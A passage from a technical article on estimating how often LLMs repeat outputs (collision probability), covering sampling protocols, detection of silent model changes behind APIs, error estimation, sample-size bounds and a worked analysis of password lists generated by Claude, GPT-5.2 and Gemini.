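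| Goes through the 100 answers in random order, without repeats | 0 | 0.01 |
| Assigns each session to one of two versions, which always answer "oak" and "maple" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Assigns each request to one of those two versions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row has a negative gap, which is impossible when samples within a session are independent. A clearly negative gap in real data is therefore a sign that samples within a session repeat each other less often than independent samples would, as the items in a list do. A positive gap is harder to interpret, because both copying and real variation between sessions can produce one.

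Whether to leave out the copies also depends on the question. A PCR copy is always an artefact, because the extra cells never existed in the patient's blood. But a stored answer that reaches a user a second time is a real repeat for that user, so it should count when we are measuring what users see, though not when we are measuring how varied the model is.

### Checking whether the model changed

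A provider may replace or modify a model while a researcher is still collecting samples. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities of output i before and after the change. The squared distance between the two versions is

D² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² = θ_A + θ_B − 2θ_AB

where θ_AB = Σ aᵢbᵢ is the collision probability between the versions. The right-hand side comes from multiplying out the square. Each term has its own set of pairs. Pairs of early samples estimate θ_A, pairs of late samples estimate θ_B, and pairs with one sample from each period estimate θ_AB. If nothing has changed, the estimate of D² averages zero, although chance can make it slightly positive or negative.

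Comparing only θ_A with θ_B is not enough, because a model can switch from one fixed answer to another, as GPT-5.6 Terra did between chat and JSON. In that case D² is 2, its maximum.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the same formula to check whether an API serves the model it claims to. To test whether a distance could be due to chance, one can shuffle the samples between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled distance is as large as the real one. If samples within a session may be dependent, it is safer to shuffle whole sessions, because copies within a session would otherwise look like a change. A small sample of long texts may contain no exact matches, so Gao and colleagues prefer a similarity kernel that counts the positions where two texts have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt, the test with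 this kernel had a median 77% chance of detecting that a model had been compressed or watermarked. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

Undetected changes can hide mode collapse. If a share w of the samples comes from version A and the rest from version B, the collision probability of the mixture is

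θ_mix = wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B − w(1 − w)D²

so mixing always lowers θ below the weighted average unless the versions are identical. Suppose each version has two equally likely answers, and they have none in common. Then θ is 0.5 for each version and D² is 1, but an even mixture has a θ of 0.25. A researcher who pooled the samples would report four effective outputs, although nobody who used the model on any given day could have seen more than two. The between-replicate estimator has the same problem, because it also estimates θ for the mixture.

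*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. At this rate, a week-long collection has about a 5% chance of running into a change. One of the eight changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The earlier study by Chauvin and colleagues found a lower rate, with 37 likely changes in 189 endpoints over more than four months. Most of the endpoints in these studies served open models through third parties, so the risk may be different for a company that serves its own model.

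Changing the system prompt can also change the outputs, even if the model stays the same. In 2025, Grok ran on X with altered system prompts on three occasions, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update.

Researchers have developed several tests for such changes, which differ mainly in the access they require:

| Test | What the tester needs | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
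| Model equality testing | Samples from both versions | Matches within and between the two sets |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the correct model | Where the API's tokens rank among those the local model would choose |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities from the API | Average log probabilities of the first token |
| Border inputs | Output tokens only | First tokens on prompts where two tokens are almost tied |

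In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues use border inputs, a method that works through collision probability, although they don't describe it that way. They send very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep the prompts that produce more than one answer. On these prompts the top two tokens are nearly tied, so θ for the first token is about 0.5. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the model always returns the same token and θ rises to 1. Hourly monitoring this way would cost about $2 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking is cheaper, at $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs.

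Both methods can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change that would hardly matter to most users. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that θ has changed for the prompts under study, but it is a reason to estimate D² on those prompts, using samples from before and after the alarm.

### A collection protocol

The simplest design is to take one sample per fresh session. Every pair of samples then comes from two different sessions, so the estimator can use all the pairs, and nothing within a single session can create a match.

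1. Start a new conversation for every request, turn off memory, and ask for a single answer. Leave the seed unset, or use a new one each time. Turn off any response cache in the collection software.

2. Send the prompts in random order, and alternate between models if there are several. Otherwise a busy hour or a faulty server may affect only one of them and look like a difference between prompts or models.

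3. Cover different times of day, but keep the whole collection short enough that a version change is unlikely. For a claim about a service over several months, collect in several short rounds and report θ for each.

4. Record the time, account, region, seed and number of cached tokens for every answer, along with the model name that the API returned.

5. To find out whether one user sees repeats, add some sessions with two or more samples. A design with one sample per session provides no information about θ_within.

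6. Estimate D² between the first and second halves of the collection. Then check whether pairs that share an account, a day or a region match more often than pairs that don't. If they do, use only the pairs that don't share it.

Separate requests cost very little when the prompt is short. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, 800 requests with 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens each cost about ten cents in total. Models that reason before answering cost more because the reasoning also counts as output. With a 10,000-token prompt, the input alone would cost $24. Prompt caching could reduce this to around $2.40 if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and the samples remain independent because the model still generates each answer separately.

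Sampling from chat products takes more work, and opening a new account for every sample is rarely practical. Ten accounts with 20 fresh chats each are a reasonable compromise. Excluding pairs that share an account removes 1,900 of the 19,900 pairs, less than 10%. With two accounts, it would remove about half.

### What an outside tester cannot rule out

Comparing answers from different sessions removes a dependence only if that dependence is confined to a single session. Suppose a service samples one answer to a prompt, stores it, and sends it to everyone who asks from then on. Every pair matches and the estimate of θ is 1, even if the model would have given a different answer each time. Using more accounts, days or regions helps only if the service stores a separate answer for each. Users can't distinguish a permanently stored answer from a model that always gives the same answer. The estimate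 is still correct for the probability that two users get the same output, but it may be completely wrong for the probability that two fresh samples from the model match.

Milder forms of this are more likely. For example, all sessions on a given day may share a hidden system prompt or the same web search results. Samples from that day then reflect the service only as it was that day, and measuring how much it varies from day to day requires samples from other days too.

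A provider could also mix models within a session. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest provider that answers randomly chosen requests with a substitute model. Each session then contains the same mixture, so θ_within and θ_between are equal and D² between any two periods is zero. Such a provider might also recognise test prompts and send them to the real model, so Zhu and colleagues want test prompts to look like ordinary traffic. Their test can detect substitution, but it needs a local copy of the correct model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

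## Computing the estimate and its error

With independent samples and a matching rule that sorts outputs into categories, the pair-count estimator takes four steps:

1. Apply the matching rule, so that every output gets a label.
2. Count how often each label occurs.
3. A label that occurs m times forms m(m − 1)/2 matching pairs. Add these up over all the labels.
4. Divide by the total number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, where N is the number of samples.

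The factors of one half cancel, which leaves

θ̂ = Σ m(m − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

The software only has to count labels, not compare every pair of outputs. A similarity kernel or a rule that isn't transitive gives no categories to count, so with either one the software has to score every pair and average the scores.

The estimator is unbiased because every pair matches with probability θ. The overlap between pairs affects only the estimator's variance, as with the between-replicate estimator.

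### Fifty passwords from Claude

A good test case comes from Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, which the security company published in February 2026. Its researchers sent Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and printed all 50 answers. They used Amazon's Bedrock service, which leaves out the system prompt of Claude's consumer apps. The temperature was 0.7. (The coding agent that wrote the test script picked this value, and the researchers didn't notice at first.)

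Irregular did not estimate θ, so the estimates and errors below are new calculations from its printed lists. With exact text as the matching rule, the Claude list gives these counts:

| Times a password occurs | Number of such passwords | Samples | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 153 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | 156 |

Fifty samples form 1,225 pairs, of which 156 match, so θ̂ = 156/1,225 = 0.127. Two people who asked for a password this way would get the same one about one time in eight. The effective number of passwords is 1/0.127, or about 7.9. The plug-in estimate would be higher, at 0.145, because it also counts each sample as matching itself.

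Irregular measured the strength of the passwords differently, by adding up the Shannon entropy of the characters at each position. This gave 27 bits, the entropy of about 130 million equally likely passwords. But the sum is only correct if the characters are independent, and is too high otherwise. Here they are far from independent. All 26 passwords that start with "G" have the same first six characters, and 18 of them are identical.

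### The standard error

Another 50 passwords would give a somewhat different estimate. Simpson published the variance of the estimator along with the estimator itself:

Var(θ̂) = [4(N − 2)(p₃ − θ²) + 2(θ − θ²)] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Here p₃ = Σ pᵢ³ is the chance that three independent draws all agree.

To see where the formula comes from, treat each pair as a yes-or-no trial. A single trial has variance θ − θ². Two pairs with no output in common are independent, so they add nothing further. But two pairs that share an output, such as samples 1 and 2 and samples 1 and 3, both match only if all three samples agree. This happens with probability p₃, whereas two unrelated pairs would both match with probability θ². The covariance is therefore p₃ − θ². Each pair shares an output with 2(N − 2) others, so if M is the number of pairs,

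Var(θ̂) = [(θ − θ²) + 2(N − 2)(p₃ − θ²)] ÷ M

Substituting M = N(N − 1)/2 gives Simpson's formula. *Practical Estimation of Renyi Entropy* (2020) uses the same breakdown into single pairs and pairs that share a sample. (If the matching rule isn't transitive, p₃ has to be the chance that one output matches each of two others.)

Estimating p₃ works like estimating θ, with triplets in place of pairs:

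p̂₃ = Σ m(m − 1)(m − 2) ÷ [N(N − 1)(N − 2)]

For Claude's passwords, this is 18 × 17 × 16 ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.042. Substituting it and θ̂ into the variance formula gives a variance of 0.0021. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.046.

Treating the 1,225 pairs as independent would give a standard error of √(0.127 × 0.873/1,225), about 0.0095, which is almost five times too small. It would ignore the covariance between pairs that share an output, which accounts for 96% of the variance. Replacing a password that occurs only once with another copy of the common one would have added 18 matches. If the common password's true probability is 0.36, the number of copies in 50 samples typically varies by three or four either way. With 15 copies and the same three other matches, θ̂ would be 0.088, and with 21 copies it would be 0.174.

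Treating the pairs as independent is exactly correct only when all outputs are equally likely, because p₃ then equals θ² and the covariance is zero. It is nearly correct when matches are very rare.

The estimated standard error has a small bias of its own. Tiffeau-Mayer, in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, points out that the average of θ̂² is larger than θ², by exactly the variance. Solving for the variance shows that the estimate above should be divided by

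1 − 2(2N − 3) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

For 50 samples this is 0.92, which raises the standard error from 0.046 to 0.048.

In simulations with 1,000 species, this corrected estimator had less bias and less scatter than the other methods Tiffeau-Mayer tested, including a bootstrap that ecologists commonly use, which adds guesses about unseen species. On plant counts from 20 sites on a Dutch island, the bootstrap gave wider error bars: 29% of pairs of sites had error bars that didn't overlap, compared with 44% under the corrected estimator. The corrected estimator can be erratic when there are few matches, so Tiffeau-Mayer suggests using the larger of its result and θ̂/M, the variance that rare, unrelated matches would produce.

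These errors are all for a single prompt. For a weighted average over several prompts, each with its own samples, the variance is the sum of the prompts' variances, each multiplied by the square of that prompt's weight. This variance accounts for random variation in the samples but not in the choice of prompts.

### Converting θ to an effective number

Although θ̂ is an unbiased estimate of θ, 1/θ̂ is a biased estimate of the effective number, 1/θ. Suppose θ is 0.15 and θ̂ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, so that it is right on average. Then 1/θ̂ is either 10 or 5, which average 7.5, but the true effective number is about 6.7. The average is too high because underestimating θ raises 1/θ̂ by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

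The estimate −log₂ θ̂ of collision entropy is also biased, as Srivastava warns. In the example, it averages 2.82 bits when the true value is 2.74. Gates defines the estimate only for samples that contain a match, since with no matches both 1/θ̂ and −log₂ θ̂ are infinite.

No formula can remove this bias for every distribution. A finite estimate based on the counts from 50 samples can take only finitely many values, so it has a maximum. The true effective number can exceed that maximum, and then the estimate's average cannot equal it. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimate of collision entropy. *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities* (Lande, 1996) compares the three most common diversity measures: the number of species, Shannon entropy and Simpson diversity (1 − θ). Of these, only Simpson diversity has an unbiased estimator.

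When the standard error is small compared with θ, the relative bias of 1/θ̂ is roughly the square of their ratio. For the passwords this is (0.046/0.127)², or about 13%, so an experiment like Irregular's would, on average, overstate the effective number by about one password and the collision entropy by about 0.1 bits.

The random error is much larger. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of θ̂ runs from 0.038 to 0.217, or 4.6 to 26 effective passwords. Calculating the interval for log θ and converting it back gives 0.063 to 0.257, or 3.9 to 16. Both methods are standard, and their results differ because 50 samples are too few for the errors to be symmetric. Claude clearly repeats itself far more than a password generator should, but we can't tell from this list whether the effective number is closer to 5 or 15.

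### Jackknife and bootstrap

Resampling methods estimate the error from the data without a variance formula. The jackknife can leave out one sample at a time, though lymphclon uses it to leave out whole replicates. Claude's passwords have 139 matches among 1,176 pairs (0.118) when one of the 18 copies is left out, and 156 (0.133) when a password that occurs only once is left out. The jackknife adds up the squared differences between these leave-one-out estimates and their average, multiplies the sum by (N − 1)/N, and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.048 here.

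The jackknife works less well when matches are rare. Irregular's list for GPT-5.2 has only one matching pair. Removing either password in the pair removes the match, so the jackknife counts the same chance event twice and roughly doubles the variance estimate. *Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy* (2026) proves a general version for data arranged in rows and columns, where the jackknife counts each chance effect about once for every row and column involved. As *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) explains, Efron and Stein proved in 1981 that the jackknife overestimates the variance on average, which is at least safer than underestimating it.

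The bootstrap draws 50 passwords from the list at random, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate. It repeats this process many times and uses the scatter of the results as the standard error. Because it draws with replacement, the same sample can appear twice, and the two copies then match. *Asymptotics of Randomly Weighted u- and v-statistics* (2012) describes the same problem for any statistic that averages over pairs, because resampling brings back the comparisons of a sample with itself. The bootstrap estimates for Claude's passwords therefore average 0.145, the same as the plug-in estimate, when they should average 0.127.

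For GPT-5.2's list, θ̂ is 0.0008 and the bootstrap average is 0.021, about 25 times as high. A list with no matches would have a bootstrap average of 0.02, and nearly every bootstrap sample would contain a match that isn't in the data.

The remedy is to track which sample each copy came from. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) does this for a score that compares how two models represent the same scenes. It weights each scene by the number of times it was drawn and sets the similarity between copies of one scene to zero. In tests of the code, the ordinary bootstrap was biased by up to about 180%, while the weighted version's bias stayed below 2%. For θ, one can ignore matches between copies of the same sample and multiply the result by N/(N − 1), which makes the average over bootstrap resamples exactly θ̂.

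For this estimator, it is possible to calculate the bootstrap standard errors exactly, without any simulation:

| Method | Standard error for Claude Opus 4.6 (θ̂ = 0.127) | Standard error for GPT-5.2 (θ̂ = 0.0008) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs treated as independent | 0.0095 | 0.0008 |
| Simpson's formula | 0.046 | 0.0008 |
| Tiffeau-Mayer's correction | 0.048 | 0.0008 |
| Jackknife | 0.048 | 0.0012 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.046 | 0.0042 |
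| Bootstrap ignoring copies | 0.047 | 0.0014 |

When one output is common, every method except the first gives nearly the same standard error, and the ordinary bootstrap's only problem is that its average is too high. When matches are rare, the ordinary bootstrap's standard error is about five times too large, and even the corrected bootstrap's is about 70% too large. *Bootstrapping Networks with Latent Space Structure* (2019) credits Bickel and Freedman with showing that simple resampling fails for "degenerate" statistics. Here the degenerate case is a distribution in which every output is equally likely.

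Simpson's formula with Tiffeau-Mayer's correction is the best default for independent samples. The jackknife is more useful when several samples come from each session, because it can leave out whole sessions at a time. None of these methods gives a usable error estimate when no samples match or all of them do. The estimated error is then zero, except that the ordinary bootstrap with no matches gives an error caused entirely by the duplicates it creates when resampling.

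### Splitting the list into blocks

Immunologists would compare separately prepared replicates. Irregular published only one list per model, but we can split Claude's 50 passwords into five consecutive blocks of ten and treat them as if they were replicates. Of the 1,000 pairs between blocks, 127 match (0.127), and of the 225 pairs within blocks, 29 match (0.129).

The close agreement is partly luck, since shuffling the list would typically produce a gap of about 0.018 in either direction. The observed gap of 0.002 is consistent with independent samples, but a small amount of copying could easily go unnoticed. The gap would not stand out until forced copies made up about 4% of the pairs within blocks, or nine pairs.

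The comparison is some evidence against copying between neighbouring requests and against a large change partway through, but only if Irregular printed the passwords in the order they arrived. The blocks were also made after the passwords were collected, so they have in common anything that applied to the whole collection, such as the account, the script and the model version. A cause that affected all 50 requests equally would raise both shares by the same amount.

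The blocks also show how little ten samples can tell us. The five blocks contain 15, 4, 6, 1 and 3 matches out of 45 pairs each, so their separate estimates of θ range from 0.02 to 0.33. Applying the jackknife to whole blocks gives a standard error of 0.042 for the between-block estimate, close to the values in the table. (With only five blocks, this number is itself very rough.)

### Comparing three models

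Irregular also collected 50 passwords each from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the same prompt and temperature. GPT-5.2 repeated one password once, and Gemini repeated none. Two of Gemini's passwords are identical except for an extra character at the end of one.

Exact matching makes Claude look far more repetitive than the others. The result is quite different if two passwords count as the same when they begin the same way. This table shows the estimated θ for four rules, with standard errors from Simpson's formula:

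| Two passwords match if they share | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | 0.127 ± 0.046 (156 pairs) | 0.0008 ± 0.0008 (1 pair) | 0 (no pairs) |
| The first six characters | 0.294 ± 0.063 (360) | 0.175 ± 0.055 (214) | 0.039 ± 0.012 (48) |
| The first two characters | 0.315 ± 0.057 (386) | 0.264 ± 0.063 (323) | 0.186 ± 0.033 (228) |
| The first character | 0.315 ± 0.057 (386) | 0.780 ± 0.074 (956) | 0.331 ± 0.039 (405) |

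With exact matching, Claude's θ is 156 times GPT-5.2's. When matching only the first two characters, it is 1.2 times as high. That difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.085, so it could easily be chance. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their variances. When matching only the first character, the order reverses. GPT-5.2 has by far the highest θ, because 44 of its 50 passwords start with "v", and Claude has the lowest, by a margin too small to be meaningful.

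Exact matching shows how often two users would get the same password. An attacker who tries likely passwords first can also exploit shared beginnings, so the looser matching rules give some indication of how easy the passwords are to guess. Claude is more repetitive than GPT-5.2 when whole passwords are compared, but not when only first letters are compared.

The samples also aren't fully comparable. GPT-5.2 usually offered three to five passwords in one reply, 135 in all, and Irregular's list of 50 takes the first from each reply. GPT-5.2's θ is therefore the probability that two users who both take the first suggestion get the same password. Adding the other 85 passwords to the sample would be a mistake, because passwords in the same reply are not independent. GPT-5.2's passwords also tend to be longer than Claude's, often 20 characters or more compared with about 16, which gives them more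 chances to differ.

### Ten samples at another temperature

Irregular also collected ten passwords from Claude at temperature 1.0, the highest that Claude allows. One password appeared twice, so one of the 45 pairs matches and θ̂ is 0.022, compared with 0.127 at temperature 0.7. Ten samples are too few to show whether raising the temperature had any effect. The fourth block of ten from the original list also has exactly one match, and if the common password had kept its probability of 0.36, ten samples would contain two copies or fewer about 24% of the time. Irregular saw no significant difference between the two sets.

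At temperature 0, all ten passwords were identical. If that password still had a probability of 0.36, the chance of getting ten copies would be about 1 in 27,000, so in this case ten samples are enough to show that the answers became more repetitive. They don't show that θ is exactly 1, although the variance formula gives a standard error of zero.

### A second collection

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, later repeated the experiment with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of unique passwords, at 35%, while the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. These results support the ranking under exact matching.

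The share of unique passwords, however, barely constrains θ. If 35% means that the 200 samples contained 70 different passwords, θ̂ could be as low as 0.01, if every password occurred two or three times, or as high as 0.43, if one password occurred 131 times. The share also tends to fall as the sample grows, because later samples have more earlier ones to repeat. Irregular's higher share, 60% (30 different passwords in 50 samples), therefore doesn't show that Claude was less repetitive in that test. Estimates of θ don't have this problem, since their average is the same for any sample size.

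The two companies also seem to have sampled from different distributions. According to GitGuardian, Claude Opus passwords always started with a lowercase letter, but only 20 of the 50 in Irregular's list do. The most common one in that list, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, starts with a capital, so it could not have appeared in GitGuardian's sample. For GPT-5.2, the string "vQ7!mZ" occurs in 42% of Irregular's passwords and 6% of GitGuardian's. A different prompt, system prompt or temperature could explain these differences, as could a change to the models. The standard error of 0.046 doesn't account for them, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary if Irregular repeated its experiment under the same conditions.

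## How many samples are needed, and what to do when nothing matches

With only 50 passwords from Claude, the standard error was more than a third of the estimate. Researchers can use the variance formula that gives this error to calculate in advance how many samples they need.

### A planning rule

Dividing the variance by θ² gives the squared relative error. When θ is small, this is roughly

(relative error)² ≈ 2/(N²θ) + 4(p₃/θ² − 1)/N

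where N is the number of samples and p₃ is the chance that three independent samples all match.

The term 2/(N²θ) is one divided by the expected number of matching pairs, so it is large when few matches are expected. N samples form about N²/2 pairs, of which about N²θ/2 should match. With 25 expected matches, the term is 0.04, which gives a relative error of 20% (the square root of 0.04). Doubling N cuts the term to a quarter.

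The term 4(p₃/θ² − 1)/N reflects uneven probabilities and is zero when all outputs are equally likely. When a few outputs are much more common than the rest, the estimate depends heavily on how often they appear in the sample. Doubling N only halves this term.

For equally likely outputs, a 20% error takes about 7.1/√θ samples. At the other extreme, one output has probability a and all the others are too rare to match. Then θ = a² and p₃ = a³, so p₃ = θ^1.5. Adibi and Krysta (2026), in *Optimal Rényi and Logarithmic Additive Functional Entropy Estimation*, show that p₃ can never be larger than this, so no distribution with the same θ needs more samples. A 20% error now takes about 100/√θ:

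| θ | Samples if all outputs are equally likely | Samples if one output supplies nearly all of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71 | 910 |
| One in a million | 7,100 | 100,000 |
| One in a trillion | 7.1 million | 100 million |

The right-hand column of the top row describes a model that gives one answer 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. Its θ is the square of 10%, and squaring doubles the relative error. To estimate θ to within 20%, we therefore have to estimate the 10% to within one percentage point, which takes about 900 samples. Seventy-one samples would contain about 25 matches on average, but nearly all of them would come from the same seven or so copies of that answer.

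Mildly uneven output probabilities increase the error only slightly. If half the outputs are twice as common as the other half, p₃/θ² is 1.08. With θ = 0.01 and 71 samples, the relative error rises from 20% to 21%.

A small pilot can supply rough values of θ and p₃. For Claude's passwords, the estimates of 0.127 and 0.042 make p₃/θ² about 2.6. The rule then gives about 160 samples for a 20% error and 630 for a 10% error. Both sample sizes are uncertain, so it makes sense to round up. Fixing N before collecting the main sample is also important, because stopping as soon as a match appears would bias the estimate upwards.

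A fixed number of requests produces far more pairs when they all use one prompt than when they are spread over many. Eight hundred samples of one prompt form 319,600 pairs, but eight samples of each of 100 prompts form only 2,800. If matches are rare, a study with many prompts may find almost none, but a study with one prompt gives no information about other prompts. At the prices used earlier for one-word answers, 7,100 samples would cost under a dollar and 7.1 million would cost about $850.

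### Could another method need fewer samples?

The pair count has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator, but a biased one might do better. Several papers from 2026 show that, in the worst case, a biased estimator can improve on the pair count by at most a constant factor.

Skórski (2026), in *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy*, studies the collision entropy −ln θ. For small errors, an error of ε in this entropy is about the same as a relative error of ε in θ. Skórski proves that the pair count achieves this accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, once N reaches a constant times

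(1/√θ) × [1/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε²]

The two parts in the brackets correspond to the planning rule's two sources of error. Cutting the chance of failure a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 7.6, so the sample grows by a factor of at most about 2.5. Earlier proofs often split the sample into blocks and took the median of the blocks' estimates to guard against an unlucky sample. Skórski shows that this is unnecessary for the plain pair count.

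If there are k possible outputs, θ is at least 1/k, so 1/√θ is at most √k. The number of samples needed therefore grows no faster than √k. Adibi and Krysta's bound on the squared relative error, 4√k/N + 2k/N², implies the same growth. With N = 100√k samples, the bound limits the relative error to about 20% for every distribution on k outputs.

No method can reliably estimate θ for every distribution with far fewer than √k samples. Suppose one output has probability 1/√k and the others share the rest about equally. Then θ is about 2/k, and half of it comes from the common output. Doubling that output's probability would raise θ to about 5/k. But if N is far below √k, the common output will probably not appear in either case, so the samples look alike and no method can tell the two values apart. Adibi and Krysta and Skórski turn versions of this argument into proofs.

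Other measures of diversity need more samples. Adibi and Krysta (2026), in *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation*, cover the probability of the most common output, and Wang (2026), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation*, covers Rényi entropies of fractional order. This table shows how the requirements grow, leaving out constant factors:

| Quantity, estimated through its entropy | Growth with k | For a million possible outputs |
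|---|---|---|
| θ, the chance that two samples match | √k | 1,000 |
| p₃, the chance that three samples match | k^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Shannon entropy, or Rényi entropy of order 1.5 | k/ln k | 72,000 |
| Probability of the most common output | k ln k | 14 million |

θ and p₃ need fewer samples because counting matching pairs or triplets estimates them without bias. No such count exists for Shannon entropy or for fractional orders. The most common output is hard to measure when many outputs are nearly as common, because chance can make any of them look like the winner.

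All these results assume independent samples from one unchanging distribution and a rule that sorts outputs into categories. The table describes the worst case over all distributions with k outputs. Most of the theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the required number of samples grows, but the planning rule is better for choosing that number.

### Why exact matching fails for long answers

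Suppose each token of an answer contributes half a bit of collision entropy, whatever came before it. Two answers that have been identical so far then choose the same next token with probability 2^−0.5, or 71%. That sounds repetitive, but for an answer of 300 tokens

θ = (2^−0.5)^300 = 2^−150

which is about 7 × 10^−46. Even if all the answers were equally likely, a 20% error would take about 3 × 10²³ samples. If a billion people each sent the prompt once a second, collecting them would take more than eight million years.

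Long answers can have a larger θ than this. When Thinking Machines Lab sampled long answers about Feynman at temperature 0, many were identical. But at ordinary temperatures, even a small chance of picking a different token at each step makes two long answers unlikely to match.

Comparing only the openings of long answers takes far fewer samples. In this example, the first ten tokens have θ = 2^−5, or about 0.03, so estimating θ with a 20% error takes between 40 and 470 samples, depending on how uneven the probabilities of the openings are.

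### When no two samples match

A sample without matches contains very little information about diversity. This was a problem for Gong and colleagues, who wanted to reward each metabolic repair for the variety it added to its group. One way to measure this is to leave the repair out and see how much the group's entropy changes. But if all the repairs in a group are different, leaving out any one of them changes the entropy by the same amount, so they all get the same credit. Gong and colleagues show that this happens with any score that depends only on which samples are equal.

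The chance that a group contains a match is at most the expected number of matches. Each group had 32 repairs, which form 496 pairs. If θ were 0.0001, at most about 5% of groups would contain a match.

When no samples match, switching to another score based on exact matches doesn't help. The pair count, the number of different outputs and the plug-in estimate of Shannon entropy depend only on how often each output occurs. Each score therefore has the same value for any 200 samples without repeats, because every output occurs once. GitGuardian found no repeats among 200 passwords from any GPT-5 model, so none of these scores can rank those models from those samples.

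Zero matches do put an upper limit on θ. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing no matches. For 50 equally likely samples, the second avoids the first with probability 1 − θ, the third avoids the first two with probability 1 − 2θ, and so on:

P(no match) = (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)…(1 − 49θ) ≈ e^(−1225θ)

because 1 + 2 + … + 49 = 1,225. Setting this to 0.05 gives θ = 3.0/1,225, or about 0.0024.

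Now suppose that one output has probability a and the others are too rare to repeat. There is no match if the common output appears at most once:

P(no match) = (1 − a)^50 + 50a(1 − a)^49

This equals 0.05 when a is about 0.091, so the upper bound on θ = a² is about 0.008, more than three times as high.

No other distribution gives a higher bound. To see this, take any two outputs, with probabilities x and y. Replace them with one output of probability √(x² + y²), and spread the leftover probability over outputs too rare to repeat. This leaves θ unchanged and keeps the total probability at x + y, so the number of samples that land on the replacements follows the same distribution as the number that landed on the original two.

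If at most one sample lands on these outputs, it can't match another in either version. If two do, they match with probability (x² + y²)/(x + y)² in both. If three or more do, at least two must match in the original version, which has only two such outputs, but they might all differ in the new one. The replacement can therefore only raise the probability that no samples match. Repeating it eventually leaves one common output, so 0.008 is the safe bound when we know nothing about the distribution. As a check, two equally common outputs that account for all of θ give a bound of 0.006, which lies between the other two.

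For larger samples, the upper bounds on θ are about 6/N² for equally likely outputs and 22.5/N² in the worst case. Irregular's 50 passwords from Gemini 3 Flash contained no matches, so Gemini's θ could be as high as 0.008, which would mean about 120 effective passwords. GitGuardian's 200 passwords also contained no matches, which limits θ to about 0.00055 and means at least 1,800 effective passwords. These bounds are more informative than an estimate of zero, but they require independent samples.

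### Using the model's own probabilities

If a model's probabilities are available, you don't need to wait for matches. Since θ = Σ pᵢ × pᵢ, and the model produces output i with probability pᵢ, θ is the average probability that the model assigns to its own samples. You can estimate it by drawing N outputs, multiplying each output's token probabilities together, and averaging the N products. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses a similar approach to improve how models choose tokens. It estimates a factor for each candidate token from the model's own continuations.

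The probability of a random sample averages θ, and its square averages Σ pᵢ × pᵢ² = p₃. The estimate from N samples therefore has variance

(p₃ − θ²)/N

The pair count's variance is about 4(p₃ − θ²)/N + 2θ/N², so it is always at least about four times as large. For Claude's passwords, the standard error would fall from 0.046 to about 0.023. The improvement is largest when all outputs are equally likely, because every sample then has probability θ, so one sample gives the exact answer. If θ were one in a trillion, the pair count would need 7.1 million samples.

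The probabilities also give strict bounds on θ. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities of all the different outputs seen so far, and m the total probability of those not yet seen. The unseen outputs can add at most m² to S, so θ lies between S and S + m². For example, if we have seen outputs with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, θ is between 0.34 and 0.38. For short answers, these bounds can be more useful than a standard error.

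The average can still be badly wrong when a rare branch supplies most of θ. In the earlier example, 90% of answers start with A and vary widely, and the other 10% start with B and are all identical. The B answer supplies more than 90% of θ, but ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it, and the estimate would then be 0.0009 instead of 0.011.

Long answers have many such branches. Suppose each of 300 tokens is a choice between two options with probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, or half a bit of collision entropy per token. Averaging the samples' probabilities would then take about 2 × 10¹⁶ samples to reach a 20% error, which is far fewer than exact matching needs but still impractical. Adding up all the squared probabilities is also impractical because the number of possible sequences is exponentially large, as *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) points out.

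A method called Power-SMC offers a way around this. *Power-SMC* was designed for a different purpose, which is to sample long answers in proportion to a power of their probabilities, but θ is the normalising sum when that power is 2. In its simplest form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Before each token, add up the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. Call the sum w.
2. Choose the next token with probability p²/w, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/2.
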